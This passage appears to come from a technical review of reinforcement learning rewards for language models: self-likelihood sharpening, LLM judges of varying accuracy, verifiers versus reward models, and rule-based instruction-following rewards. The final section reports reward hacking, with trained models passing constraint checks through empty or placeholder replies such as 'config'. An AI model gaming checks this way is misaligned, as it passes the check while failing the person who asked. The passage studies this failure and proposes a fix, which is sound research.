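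Huang and colleagues extend the term sharpening to any score that comes from the model alone, which they call a self-reward. Self-likelihood is the simplest case. A fully sharpened model always gives the answer with the highest self-reward. One way to train a model toward this is to sample N answers for each prompt, keep the one with the highest self-reward, and fine-tune on those answers. Another is reinforcement learning on the self-reward with a KL penalty. The researchers tested sampling and selection without fine-tuning on seven models and six tasks, with N = 50, and it often beat choosing the most likely token at each step.

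According to the theory, the base model limits sharpening in two ways. First, a perfectly sharpened model always gives the answer that the base model ranks highest, so the ranking learned in pretraining caps its accuracy. Second, training must find that answer, and Huang and colleagues prove that the number of samples this takes depends on coverage, the probability that the base model gives to high-quality answers. If that probability is 1%, fifty samples include a good answer about 40% of the time. If it is one in a million, they include one about 0.005% of the time, so training almost never has a good answer to reinforce.

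Only the second limit applies when a verifier gives the reward, because a verifier can mark the model's most common answer wrong. GRPO still samples from the model it is training, so a correct answer with a probability of 0.1% appears in under 2% of groups of sixteen. But Huang and colleagues show that, in theory, reinforcement learning can succeed without good coverage if the algorithm deliberately explores answers that the base model would seldom write. Coverage can also improve during training, as easier problems build skills that harder ones require. In the arithmetic experiment, Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained with the accurate reward surpassed the best of sixteen answers from the untrained model. Wu and colleagues think that it had extended its reliable single-step arithmetic to longer chains. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, trained with the same reward, did not surpass its own best of sixteen. The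 best of sixteen is a modest estimate of what a model can reach, though, since a few hundred samples might have contained better answers.

Sharpening alone does not explain everything reinforcement learning achieves. In *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026) found that sharpening gave smaller and less stable gains than rewards for correct answers.

### Judges of very different accuracy

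Random rewards are an extreme case. Developers more often have a reward that is right most of the time, and they want to know how much its errors harm training. In *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models on medical, financial and legal questions, each with a rubric of weighted criteria. A prompted LLM judge, which the paper calls a verifier, marked each criterion as met or not. For the medical questions, the reward was the total weight of the criteria met, with negative weights for faults, divided by the total positive weight.

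The researchers screened 52 judges and trained models with 12 of them. They used three expensive frontier models, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5, as references, measured how often each training judge agreed with these references, and scored the finished models. The table shows selected results for trained models of three sizes on the hard questions of HealthBench, the medical benchmark.

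| Training judge | Agreement with references | 8B | 4B | 1.7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 85% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
| GPT oss 20B | 81% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 79% | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3 8B | 77% | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 65% | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.19 |
| LFM2 24B | 52% | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.03 |

The 8B model did as well when trained with a judge with 65% agreement as with one with 81%. Training with LFM2 24B, whose verdicts were close to guesswork, still improved the 8B model but made the two smaller models worse. A stronger base model thus seemed to depend less on the quality of the judge, as this view would predict. In finance, six of the eight judges raised the 8B model's score from 0.23 to 0.45 or 0.46, although their agreement ranged from 81% to 91%.

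One reason may be that a mistake the judge makes equally on all eight answers to a prompt leaves their advantages unchanged. Only errors that change the answers' scores relative to each other affect training, and overall agreement does not measure these errors separately.

There were large exceptions. With Qwen3 8B as the judge, all three models scored at most roughly half of what they reached with most other judges, and less than they had scored before training, despite 77% agreement. Plesner and colleagues could not explain why. On the mixed set of hard and easier medical questions, the best judge raised the 4B model's score only from 0.38 to 0.41 and the 1.7B model's from 0.29 to 0.33, and several judges made them worse. The evidence that a cheap judge is good enough therefore comes mainly from the 8B model. The researchers did not repeat runs under controlled conditions to measure chance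 variation, and they never trained with a reference judge, so a more expensive reward might have done better. Still, the savings are large, since grading a thousand medical tasks cost $133 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $0.45 with Gemma 4 26B.

Response length complicates the comparison. With every judge, the average answer grew to about 4,900 tokens, just under the limit of 5,000, from about 2,400 in the financial runs and 1,900 in the legal runs. By the end, the limit cut off between 35% and 96% of answers, depending on the run. The 96% came from the finance run judged by GPT oss 120B. That judge agreed with the references 90% of the time, but the run scored only 0.38, perhaps partly because of truncation. Longer answers can cover more material and so satisfy more criteria, which means the scores may be similar partly because answers grew longer under every judge. Plesner and colleagues did not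 test whether the added text was useful.

When LFM2 24B was the judge, by contrast, the 1.7B model's average medical answer shrank from 808 tokens at step 9 to about one token by step 49. A bad enough reward can evidently destroy abilities that the base model had.

All twelve judges applied the same rubrics, so the study varied the reward's accuracy but not what it was meant to measure. The study is good evidence that training can work despite many grading errors, but it cannot show that a rubric, a format check and a reward model would improve the same skills.

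### Predictions that separate the two views

If the base model and its data matter more, replacing the base model should change the outcome of training more than replacing the reward would. Extra pretraining on relevant text should also make the same reward more effective. There is no particular reason to expect either result if the reward decides which skills improve. Wu and colleagues cite work in which further training on mathematical text improved Llama models both before and after reinforcement learning.

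If this view is right, methods with no reward should also recover much of the gain. Making Qwen2.5-Math-7B begin its answers with Python raised its score by 15 points, about half the gain from correct labels. Gains should be largest on problems that the base model already solves occasionally and should vanish where it never succeeds, however accurate the reward. A skill can also improve under a reward that does not measure it, provided that the reward triggers a helpful habit. This may be why chat training raised a Llama model's MATH-500 score.

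The two views disagree most about runs that use the same base model and prompts and differ only in the reward. On the base-model view, any reasonably informative rewards should improve roughly the same skills by similar amounts. If the reward determines which skills improve, those skills should differ between runs, and each run should do best on what its own reward measures.

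## Experiments that vary the reward while holding the prompts fixed

In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) varied the prompts and the reward separately. They trained the same base model on several sets of prompts, used more than one reward on some of those sets, and kept the rest of the training setup fixed.

### One recipe and three sets of prompts

The main model was Qwen3-4B-Base, a pretrained model with 4 billion parameters. Each run used 5,000 prompts. The mathematics prompts were competition problems, and the web prompts were questions, mostly from science and engineering, with reference answers. The chat prompts were open-ended requests, such as one for affordable places to stay in Hong Kong. Only 4.4% of the chat prompts concerned mathematics or statistics.

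A rule compared each mathematics answer with the reference answer. For the web questions, a small language model trained for this task compared the final answer with the reference. Yin and colleagues call both verifiers, although the second is not a fixed program. In other runs, the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored the whole response without seeing a reference answer. Chat prompts have no reference answers, so only the reward model could score them.

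Training used proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that trains a second network, the critic, to predict the final reward from the text so far. With the settings in this study, the advantage of token t in answer y is

advantage of token t = r(x, y) − V(x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

where V is the critic's prediction. Training makes a token more likely if the answer went on to score better than the critic expected. The model wrote one answer to each of 1,024 prompts, updated, and repeated this 60 times with no KL penalty. The two runs on mathematics prompts used the same problems in the same order and differed only in the reward.

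The table gives the main results in percent. HumanEval and MBPP contain short Python programming problems. Arena-Hard measures the win rate against an early version of GPT-4 on 500 user requests.

| Prompts and reward | MATH-500 | AIME | HumanEval | MBPP | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 44.1 | 4.3 | 26.5 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 61.1 | 29.9 | 64.2 |
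| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 57.6 | 34.3 | 65.8 |
| Web, verifier | 77.6 | 12.1 | 84.2 | 62.2 | 35.1 | 65.9 |
| Web, reward model | 78.6 | 11.4 | 78.0 | 56.1 | 47.8 | 73.7 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 56.4 | 61.2 | 79.4 |

On MATH-500, neither the reward nor the prompts made much difference. The five runs scored within 2.2 points of each other, or eleven problems out of 500. A model trained almost entirely on chat, with a reward that did not check answers, did about as well as one trained on competition problems with an answer check. The runs on mathematics and web prompts gained roughly as much on HumanEval as the chat run, even though their prompts contained almost no programming. One would expect these results if training mostly draws out abilities that the base model already has.

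On AlpacaEval 2, which tests open-ended responses, replacing a verifier with the reward model added 4.4 points with the mathematics prompts and 12.7 with the web prompts. Changing the prompts from mathematics to chat while keeping the reward model added 26.9. The prompts therefore had the larger effect, but how much they helped depended on the reward. Moving from mathematics to web prompts added 13.5 points under the reward model and only 5.2 under a verifier.

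Yin and colleagues suggest that the reward matters more when answers to the prompts can differ in more than the final result. Solutions to a competition problem differ little in helpfulness or tone, so a reward model has few such differences to reinforce. A verifier does not reward these differences even when they are present, and extra data does not correct this. Another team trained General-Reasoner-4B from the same base model with the same small verifier and 46 times as many web prompts, and it scored only 30.3 on AlpacaEval 2. Training on conversations was not enough either, since supervised training on 5,000 chat examples from a different dataset left the score at 2.6.

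### Exceptions on harder mathematics and code

Training with the verifier gave the highest score on AIME, averaged over 32 attempts at each of 90 problems from 2024 to 2026. Its lead over the reward model on the same mathematics prompts was 1.8 points, close to the difference Yin and colleagues found when they trained one of their mixed configurations twice and got 14.4% and 12.9%. On the larger Qwen3-8B-Base, the order reversed. Training on mathematics prompts gave 13.5% with the verifier and 14.9% with the reward model, and training on chat prompts with the reward model gave 15.7%. The evidence that a verifier helps most on the hardest problems is therefore weak.

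Training with the reward model gave MBPP scores 3.5 points lower than training with the verifier on mathematics prompts, and 6.1 points lower on web prompts. The 8B model showed no such loss on mathematics prompts. Replacing the reward model in the 4B chat run with another from the same Skywork series raised MBPP from 56.4% to 61.4%, so the loss may be specific to one reward model. The two smaller reward models gave similar mathematics and Arena-Hard scores but lower AlpacaEval 2 scores, about 54 instead of 61.2. All three reward models were trained on the same preference data, so this comparison tests the effect of their size and underlying model more than the effect of their preferences.

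GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions, was the only benchmark on which some runs failed to improve. The verifier run on mathematics stayed at 43.4% and the one on web questions fell to 38.9%, while the reward-model runs trained on the same prompts reached 49.0% and 45.5%. However, with only 198 questions, the scores fluctuate widely. The verifier run on web questions had scored 53.5% a third of the way through training.

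### What the shared gains consist of

All five runs improved at mathematics, code and conversation, including the runs whose reward had nothing to do with conversation. Part of the improvement came from the base model learning to answer properly at all. Before training, 25.6% of its Arena-Hard responses reached the 4,096-token limit, compared with 3.2% after training with the verifier on mathematics. That run's model solved 7.3% of HumanEval problems after one pass through the prompts and 81.1% after five. Yin and colleagues attribute the low early scores mostly to the response format.

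Training with the verifier on mathematics alone raised the Arena-Hard score from 26.5 to 64.2, about 70% of the chat run's improvement, which qualifies the conclusion that open-ended gains require a reward model. The base model in that run often failed to stop writing. The same training had almost no effect on conversation when the starting model already followed instructions, as the Llama results below show.

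To look for evidence of better reasoning on MATH-500, the researchers had a language model classify each wrong answer as a formatting error or a reasoning error, then corrected some of the labels. Reasoning errors fell from 26.6% of all answers to between 19.6% and 21.6% in the four runs they compared. Formatting errors were rare from the start, at 1.8%. But the researchers counted endless repetition, stray formatting markers and answers that only restated the problem as reasoning errors, and the published breakdown does not separate these from mathematical mistakes. Some of the fall could therefore come from the model avoiding these failures rather than reasoning better.

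Across the 90 AIME problems, the base model solved 33.3% at least once in 32 attempts (pass@32), the mathematics verifier run 38.9% and the chat run 36.7%, which is only three more problems than the base model. On AIME 2026 alone, the base model solved the most, at 36.7%, compared with 30.0% for the mathematics verifier run and 26.7% for the chat run. Training clearly made correct answers more frequent, but the sample is too small to show whether it also widened the range of problems the model can solve.

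### Length, style and a second judge

The median answer on AlpacaEval was 668 tokens before training, about 440 after training with a verifier and 729 after training with the reward model on chat. Length does not explain the difference between rewards on the mathematics prompts, because training with the reward model led to shorter answers there, with a median of 400 tokens, and still gave the higher score. On the version of Arena-Hard that adjusts for length and for formatting such as headings and lists, the chat run led the mathematics verifier run by 77.0 to 62.8, nearly the same gap as without the adjustment.

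Qwen2-72B-Instruct judged both open-ended benchmarks. When Yin and colleagues repeated the judging with Gemini 3.8 Flash, the AlpacaEval 2 score fell from 61.2 to 21.9 for the chat run and from 29.9 to 8.9 for the mathematics verifier run. The chat run still scored higher, but its lead shrank from 31 points to 13. They did not submit the runs that used the reward model on mathematics or web prompts to the second judge, so the evidence for the effect of changing only the reward comes from a single judge. Whether such judges measure real improvement is a separate problem.

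The researchers also varied the amount of chat data. The AlpacaEval 2 score rose from 34.8 with about 1,000 prompts to 46.4 with 3,000 and 61.2 with 5,000, while the MATH-500 score was already 76.4% with the smallest set. But runs with more prompts also trained for longer: 15, 30 and 60 rounds of updates. The 5,000-prompt run scored 42.4 on AlpacaEval 2 after 20 rounds and 45.1 after 40, close to the 3,000-prompt run's score after 30. The extra training may therefore explain most of the apparent benefit of extra prompts.

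### Mixing the rewards and applying them in turn

Developers usually want a model that is good at both mathematics and conversation, so Yin and colleagues also trained models on both. In the first two rows below, training mixed equal numbers of mathematics and chat prompts. In the last two, a second full training run followed the first.

| Training | MATH-500 | AIME | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
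| Mixed, reward model scores everything | 78.6 | 12.9 | 54.0 | 76.6 |
| Mixed, verifier scores the mathematics | 81.0 | 14.1 | 46.5 | 76.3 |
| Mathematics with verifier, then chat with reward model | 83.2 | 14.7 | 48.8 | 80.3 |
| Chat with reward model, then mathematics with verifier | 80.4 | 13.2 | 52.2 | 80.2 |

Chat prompts did not harm mathematics in any of these runs. The researchers conclude that the verifier slightly improves results on competition problems but lowers the AlpacaEval 2 score. The improvement is doubtful, because a second run of the all-reward-model mixture, with a different random seed, scored 80.6% on MATH-500 and 14.4% on AIME, which is as good as the run with the verifier. The loss on AlpacaEval 2 is larger than the difference between the two seeds, but it could have another cause. In the run with two rewards, the team divided the reward model's scores by 20 to bring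 them closer to the verifier's 0 or 1. Unlike GRPO, PPO does not rescale rewards within each prompt, so the division could have changed how strongly the chat half influenced training.

Running the verifier first and the reward model second gave the best mathematics scores of any 4B run, but these models had twice as much training as the others, and there is no single-reward run of the same length to compare them with. A second stage that used a verifier on mathematics prompts partly undid the first, lowering AlpacaEval 2 from 61.2 to 52.2. A second stage that used a verifier on web questions left it at 60.4. Since both stages rewarded correctness, the choice of prompts determined how much of the earlier skill survived.

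### A larger Qwen model and a Llama model

Yin and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Qwen3-8B-Base and with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions.

| Training | Qwen 8B: MATH-500 | Qwen 8B: AlpacaEval 2 | Llama 3B: MATH-500 | Llama 3B: AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 68.4 | 14.2 | 43.6 | 20.8 |
| Mathematics, verifier | 82.4 | 35.6 | 46.8 | 23.3 |
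| Mathematics, reward model | 79.8 | 39.1 | 47.8 | 29.9 |
| Chat, reward model | 81.0 | 63.6 | 47.2 | 35.1 |

The larger Qwen model followed the same pattern as the smaller one. Training Llama on mathematics with the verifier added only 2.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 1.2 on Arena-Hard. Replacing the verifier with the reward model on the same problems added another 6.6 and 4.2 points. This is the study's clearest sign that the reward itself affects open-ended quality, because Llama had less to gain from learning basic answering habits.

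Llama's mathematics scores improved much less, by three or four points in the runs shown, and declined slightly with the verifier on web questions. Bhaskar and colleagues had similarly found that chat training with a Skywork reward model barely changed the MATH-500 score of a Llama model that reasoned before answering. How much a chat reward improves mathematics evidently depends on the base model. The study does not include a run with random rewards, which would have shown how much of Qwen's improvement needed an informative reward.

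### Five ways to check the same mathematics

*Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (Fetanat, 2026) compared more closely related rewards. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained with GRPO on one set of school and competition mathematics problems, using one of five rewards: an exact text match, a match within a small numerical tolerance, a symbolic comparison that recognizes equal expressions, or the verdict of either of two LLM judges. The stronger judge had 72 billion parameters, and the weaker had 7 billion, the same as the model being trained.

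Training with a weak judge, a strong judge or a string comparison as the reward led to nearly the same improvement. All seven trained models, including two repeats with new random seeds, gained between 28 and 33 points on pass@32. Fetanat then graded every saved answer by all five methods, and the measured gains for any one model differed by at most 1.1 points.

However, the starting score was oddly low. With 32 attempts per problem, the untrained model solved only 61% to 65% of a test set made up mostly of school problems, while the smaller Qwen3-4B-Base solves 71.6% of competition problems in a single attempt. Something other than mathematical ability may have held the model back, perhaps the prompt or the answer limit, and any of the five rewards could have fixed that problem. All five also rewarded the same thing, a correct answer. The experiment shows that the method of checking answers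 made little difference to this model, but it doesn't show what a reward for something else would have done.

The coding half of the study failed. Fetanat found that his program for running unit tests never ran some of them and gave credit to code that had passed no tests, so he discarded the three models trained on those rewards. That left the models trained on rewards from LLM judges. Before these models were trained, both judges already accepted at least one of 32 answers on over 95% of problems. The gains after training, 0.2 to 1.4 points, are too small to interpret.

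### When a rule cannot recognize a correct answer

Different rewards for correctness produce different results when answers are hard to compare. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base on two collections of problems, using three verifiers for each. DeepScaleR contains competition problems with mostly numerical answers. The paper's Principia Collection, generated with language models, contains problems whose answers are equations, matrices, sets and other expressions that can be correct in many different forms. The table gives the average score on a group of mathematics and science tests, where the base model scored 13.3.

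| Training problems | Rule | Small trained verifier | GPT-OSS-120B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | 28.7 | 29.9 | 30.5 |
| Principia Collection | 16.3 | 9.5 | 31.8 |

The three rewards produced nearly equal results when the answers were numerical, but very different results when the answers were complex expressions. Training the same base model on the same complex-expression problems lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 from 12.5% to 5.5% with the rule and 0.4% with the small verifier, but raised it to 22.7% with the large judge.

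Yin and colleagues used the same small verifier successfully on web questions. It agreed with human labels on 83% of 168 difficult cases, far more often than the rule did, yet it was the worse reward. The test cases came from disagreements between the rule and a strong model, which exaggerates the rule's weakness. The verifier may have been the worse reward because the two scorers make different mistakes. A model can learn to exploit a verifier that accepts wrong answers, whereas a rule that rejects correct answers in an unfamiliar form leaves the model with less to learn from. Aggarwal and colleagues did not measure these errors during training, so this explanation is a guess.

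### Rules, reward models and judges that reason

In another experiment, Aggarwal and colleagues compared all the scorers that do not rely on likelihood. They used GRPO with a weak KL penalty to train Qwen3-1.7B, a small model that had already had extensive post-training. They trained it on either 3,000 mathematics problems whose answers a rule can check or 3,000 whose answers a rule cannot check. The rule was the program Math-Verify, and the reward models included a Skywork model that Yin's team also used.

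The LLM judges wrote out their reasoning before scoring an answer, and training used only the score. The team calls this approach RLLM, for reinforcement learning with a language model as the reward model. Their best judge had 32 billion parameters and was itself trained with reinforcement learning. They sampled answers from the 1.7B model, had GPT-OSS-120B label them as correct or incorrect, and rewarded the judge for matching those labels. The table shows average accuracy on five mathematics competitions, starting from 35.2%.

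| Reward | Sees the reference answer | Easy-to-check problems | Hard-to-check problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | yes | 39.6 | 35.7 |
| Skywork reward model | no | 37.3 | 36.0 |
| Trained judge | yes | 40.9 | 43.2 |
| Trained judge | no | 41.2 | 43.4 |

Training with the rule on the hard-to-check problems produced almost no improvement. The researchers had selected these problems because the rule could not confirm their answers, so it would often have given every answer in a group a zero. The easy-to-check problems allow a fairer comparison, and there the rule came within about one and a half points of the judge, with the reward model further behind. The rewards ranked similarly on a physics test whose problems were unlike the training material. After training on hard-to-check mathematics, accuracy on this test rose from 15.6% to 18.8% with the judge that saw no reference, 16.9% with the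 reward model and 16.0% with the rule.

The judge was also four times the size of the reward model, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of scorer type. Among scorers with about 8 billion parameters, a prompted Llama judge and the Skywork model did about equally well on the hard problems, averaging 35.7% and 36.0%. Yet when Qwen3-1.7B judged its own answers, accuracy rose to 38.8%, higher than with any of the three reward models tested. In that case, the ability to reason about a solution seems to have helped more than size.

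Training the judge may have helped less than it appears from the averages. The average on hard problems was 43.4% with the trained judge and 41.9% with the same 32B model only prompted to judge. Many scores on one competition, HMMT 2024, are whole thirtieths such as 26.7% and 33.3%, which looks like one attempt at each of 30 problems, although the stated method averages sixteen attempts. On the other four competitions, the trained judge averages 45.9% and the prompted judge 45.7%. Both still beat the rule and the reward model, which each average about 39% there.

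These results differ from those of Yin and colleagues, who found that a reward model nearly matched a verifier at mathematics. A likely reason is that Qwen3-1.7B, unlike a base model, had already learned basic answering habits, so further progress depended more on distinguishing correct reasoning from incorrect.

### Open-ended requests and legal work

For tasks with no correct answer, Aggarwal and colleagues trained on 1,000 real chatbot conversations. They compared rewards from two reward models with rewards from Qwen3-1.7B judging its own answers. The judge scored the answers in pairs, in both orders, and each answer's reward was its average score. Arena-Hard 2.0 has separate scores for difficult requests and creative writing. The table gives win rates for the model when it reasons before answering.

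| Reward | AlpacaEval 2 | Difficult requests | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5 | 6.4 | 6.9 |
| Athene reward model | 38.0 | 4.3 | 15.8 |
| Skywork reward model | 43.0 | 6.0 | 8.4 |
| Qwen3-1.7B as judge | 43.9 | 8.5 | 14.7 |

Training on the same prompts with the Athene reward model more than doubled the creative writing score but lowered the score for difficult requests. Training with Skywork raised the AlpacaEval 2 score but did little to improve the other two. The differences in creative writing are well outside the reported margins of about two points. This is direct evidence that the choice of reward can determine which skills improve, even when both scorers are reward models.

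The number of answers the judge scored at once also changed the outcome. When the judge scored answers one at a time instead of in pairs, the fine-tuned model reached 5.3 on difficult requests and 12.4 on creative writing. When the judge scored them in groups of three, the model reached 10.1 and 13.1.

In *LexReward* (2026), a study of legal tasks, GRPO with rule-based rewards mainly improved the final answer, while scores for its legal basis stagnated or declined. The rule gave full credit for a correct conclusion regardless of how the model reached it. GRPO with a reward model for legal writing scored highest on all three dimensions tested, and raised one group of five measures by an average of 6 points over supervised training. That reward model was based on the same taxonomy of legal skills that the study set out to improve, so it had an advantage on tests of those skills.

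### Comparisons that are still missing

The models in all the general-purpose experiments had between 1.7 and 8 billion parameters and wrote single answers to single prompts. Larger models may gain less from learning basic answering habits, and a reward can shape more behavior in agents that work through many steps. Neither Yin's team nor the RLLM experiments tested how well models follow exact instructions, such as a word limit. Bhaskar and colleagues found that chat training with a reward model damaged this skill.

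Neither comparison includes a likelihood reward. No known study of text or speech models has trained the same starting model on the same prompts separately with a likelihood reward, a rule and an LLM judge. Kwiatkowski and colleagues come closest. They found that a log-probability reward performed as well as pass-or-fail rewards on two sets of mathematics problems, but they did not compare it with an LLM judge.

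## Whether rule-based rewards teach instruction following or only passing the check

A program can easily check a word limit or a required keyword, so developers often use rule-based rewards to teach models to follow exact instructions. Each training prompt combines a request, such as writing a recipe for tiramisu, with constraints that a program can test, such as a minimum of 300 words. Researchers call this verifiable instruction following, but the program verifies only the constraints, so a reply of 300 random words would pass.

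### Training on constraints

The most common test of instruction following, IFEval, uses 25 types of constraint, and many leading models score above 80% on it. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) suspected that models had overfitted to these types. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, they introduced IFBench, which combines 300 requests from real chatbot users with 58 new types of constraint, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both leading models at the time, scored below 50% on IFBench.

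The researchers then trained several models with GRPO, rewarding them for each constraint they met. The training constraints came from IFEval and from 29 additional types, none of which appear in IFBench. The table shows the results for Tülu 3 8B, an open model that had already received supervised training and DPO.

| | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 | 68.7 |
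| After | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 | 66.4 |

The gain on IFBench shows that the model learned more than how to pass the checks it trained on. But this transfer had limits, since IFEval scores were consistently lower when the numbers in the training constraints came from a different range than those in the test, such as a maximum sentence count set between 20 and 40 instead of between 1 and 20.

Mathematics and general knowledge scores barely changed, while the AlpacaEval 2 score fell by 12 points, so the model had kept most of its abilities but wrote worse answers. In one example, the task was to work out how far a flower shop should cut its prices to maximize profit, in an answer of at least 972 words with several highlighted sections and keywords such as "shoulder" and "interview". The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never attempted the problem. Pyatkin and colleagues call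 this over-optimization and propose adding a reward model's score to the check.

The Tülu model improved much less when the researchers used the checks to build preference pairs. On the same prompts, it scored 89.7% on IFEval after GRPO, but 79.7% after DPO on passing and failing answers from other models. Pairs can be hard to form because each needs one passing and one failing answer. Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, sampled 64 answers to each instruction from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and could form pairs for only about 20% of the instructions.

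### Passing without answering

Guo and colleagues also measured how often models take shortcuts. One of their prompts asks for a blog post title in double angle brackets and shows the word "title" in brackets as a pattern, so a model can pass by copying the pattern. They wrote other trap prompts like this, kept them all out of training, and used a program to detect copied placeholders, dummy list entries and filler repetition. When they trained the Qwen model on program checks alone, it took a shortcut on as many as 66% of the traps. A KL penalty did not prevent this. The rate in ordinary use would presumably be lower, because the traps are designed to provoke shortcuts.

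In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) found similar behavior in frontier models. They gave each model the IFBench requests with and without the constraints. Constraint satisfaction is the percentage of prompts on which a response passes the checks. Response quality is how well the response answers the request, rated from 1 to 10 and averaged over three LLM judges.

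Every model they compared in this way wrote good answers to the requests alone and worse ones when a constraint was added. Quality fell most in the models that satisfied constraints most often. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, gave a substantive explanation that scored 9.33 when it received only the request. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which scored 2.00 for quality but earned full credit on IFBench. Artificial Analysis, a widely used evaluation platform, measures instruction following only by IFBench's constraint score, so it would count this reply as a success.

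These models differ in many ways besides their rewards, so comparing them cannot show that training on constraints caused the problem. The Olmo 3 models allow a closer comparison because the Allen Institute released checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three pairs Yoon and colleagues tested, constraint satisfaction rose and response quality fell. But the training also included mathematics, code and chat, so the constraints may not have caused the whole decline.

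The Allen Institute's own results in *Olmo 3* are more mixed. Each arrow in the table goes from the DPO checkpoint to the checkpoint after reinforcement learning. The 32B Think model has a second arrow because the team later extended its training from 750 to 2,300 steps.

| Model | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 32B Think | 34.4 → 47.6 → 68.1 | 78.6 → 74.2 → 69.1 |
| 32B Instruct | 36.3 → 39.7 | 69.7 → 59.8 |
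| 7B Instruct | 29.3 → 32.3 | 43.3 → 40.9 |
| 7B Think | 28.3 → 41.6 | 50.6 → 52.1 |

The 7B Think model improved at following constraints without getting worse at chat. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) evaluated this model separately and found a larger chat gain, from 45.2 to 51.4. The Olmo team credits the LLM judge that scored the chat prompts with keeping responses well formed. But AlpacaEval mostly measures ordinary chat, so a model can do well on it while neglecting a request that comes with a difficult constraint.

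### Training the same models with and without a quality signal

To isolate the effect of the reward, Yoon and colleagues used GRPO to train five configurations: Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B, each with and without thinking mode, and Tülu 3 8B. They trained on about 95,000 prompts with one to five constraints each. One set of runs used the share of constraints met as the reward. The other used their method, CALIF, which adds a signal meant to protect quality. The table gives averages over the five configurations.

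| Training | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Response quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Verifier alone | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

Training with the verifier alone lowered quality in all five configurations. One prompt asked for definitions of preludes, caprichos, romances and ballads, with "!?!?" in place of bullet points. The trained model listed the four words after the required marks and defined none of them. Another prompt asked for an explanation of a Python function that used no word more than five times. The model replied only "config", which passed the verifier's check.

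Constraints on word choice produced the largest gain in compliance and the largest loss of quality, and responses to these prompts became much shorter. A short response has fewer chances to repeat a word or break a pattern, so some of the transfer to unseen constraints may come from a general tendency to write less. That tendency would help responses pass many of the new checks but make the answers worse.

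Quality fell by an average of 2.05 points on prompts where the original model failed the check and the trained one passed. It also fell by an average of 1.26 points on prompts where both models passed.

### The term a verifier omits

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to explain what is missing from the reward. For a request x, constraints c and a response y,

p(y | x, c) = p(c | y, x) · p(y | x) / p(c | x)

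The left side is the probability of the response given the whole prompt. On the right, p(c | y, x) is the probability that the response meets the constraints, and p(y | x) is the probability of that response to the request alone. The denominator is the same for every response, so the best response maximizes

log p(c | y, x) + log p(y | x)

The verifier measures only the first term. Both "config" and a careful explanation that avoids repetition meet the constraint, so they get the same reward. The second term distinguishes them, because hardly anyone would answer a request to explain a function with just "config".

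The researchers estimate this term with a frozen copy of the original model, which computes the response's average log-probability per token when the prompt contains only the request. For Qwen3-1.7B, training with the verifier alone lowered this average from −1.50 to −5.91, so the geometric mean probability per token fell from about 22% to 0.3%.

The second term is only a rough guide to quality, since a fluent but wrong answer can have a high probability. The derivation also doesn't explain why quality fell. In theory, a pass-or-fail reward with a KL penalty doesn't change the relative proportions of the answers that pass, so empty answers should not displace good ones. Real training evidently departed from this, since quality fell even on prompts that the model passed both before and after training.

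A stronger KL penalty did not solve the problem. Raising its coefficient from 0.001 to 0.05 restored Qwen3-1.7B's original quality score of 3.98, but constraint satisfaction was 23.0%, barely above its initial 22.2%.

### A likelihood bonus with two bounds

CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following) restores the missing likelihood term in a limited form. Simply rewarding high likelihood led to long, repetitive responses, so CALIF defines a range of acceptable likelihood values for each prompt.

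Before training, the original model writes one response to the full prompt and another to the request without its constraints. The frozen copy scores both as answers to the request alone. The score of the first response becomes the lower bound, ℓ₀, and that of the second becomes the upper bound, ℓ₁. During training, a new response with likelihood score ℓ that meets a share v of the constraints receives the following reward:

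| Likelihood score | Reward |
|---|---|
| ℓ below ℓ₀ | v |
| ℓ between ℓ₀ and ℓ₁ | v + α if v is above 0, otherwise 0 |
| ℓ above ℓ₁ | 0 |

The bonus α is 0.1 in the main experiments. Suppose the bounds are −1.5 and −1.0. A response that meets every constraint earns 1 if its likelihood score is −5, 1.1 if it is −1.2, and 0 if it is −0.6. If the lower bound exceeds the upper one, no response to that prompt gets a bonus. The method needs no judge or reward model and adds at most one pass through the frozen copy for each response.

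Removing either bound from the Qwen3-1.7B run showed why the method needs both.

| Reward | Constraint satisfaction (%) | Response quality | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 22.2 | 3.98 | 485 |
| Verifier alone | 41.4 | 2.16 | 152 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | 550 |
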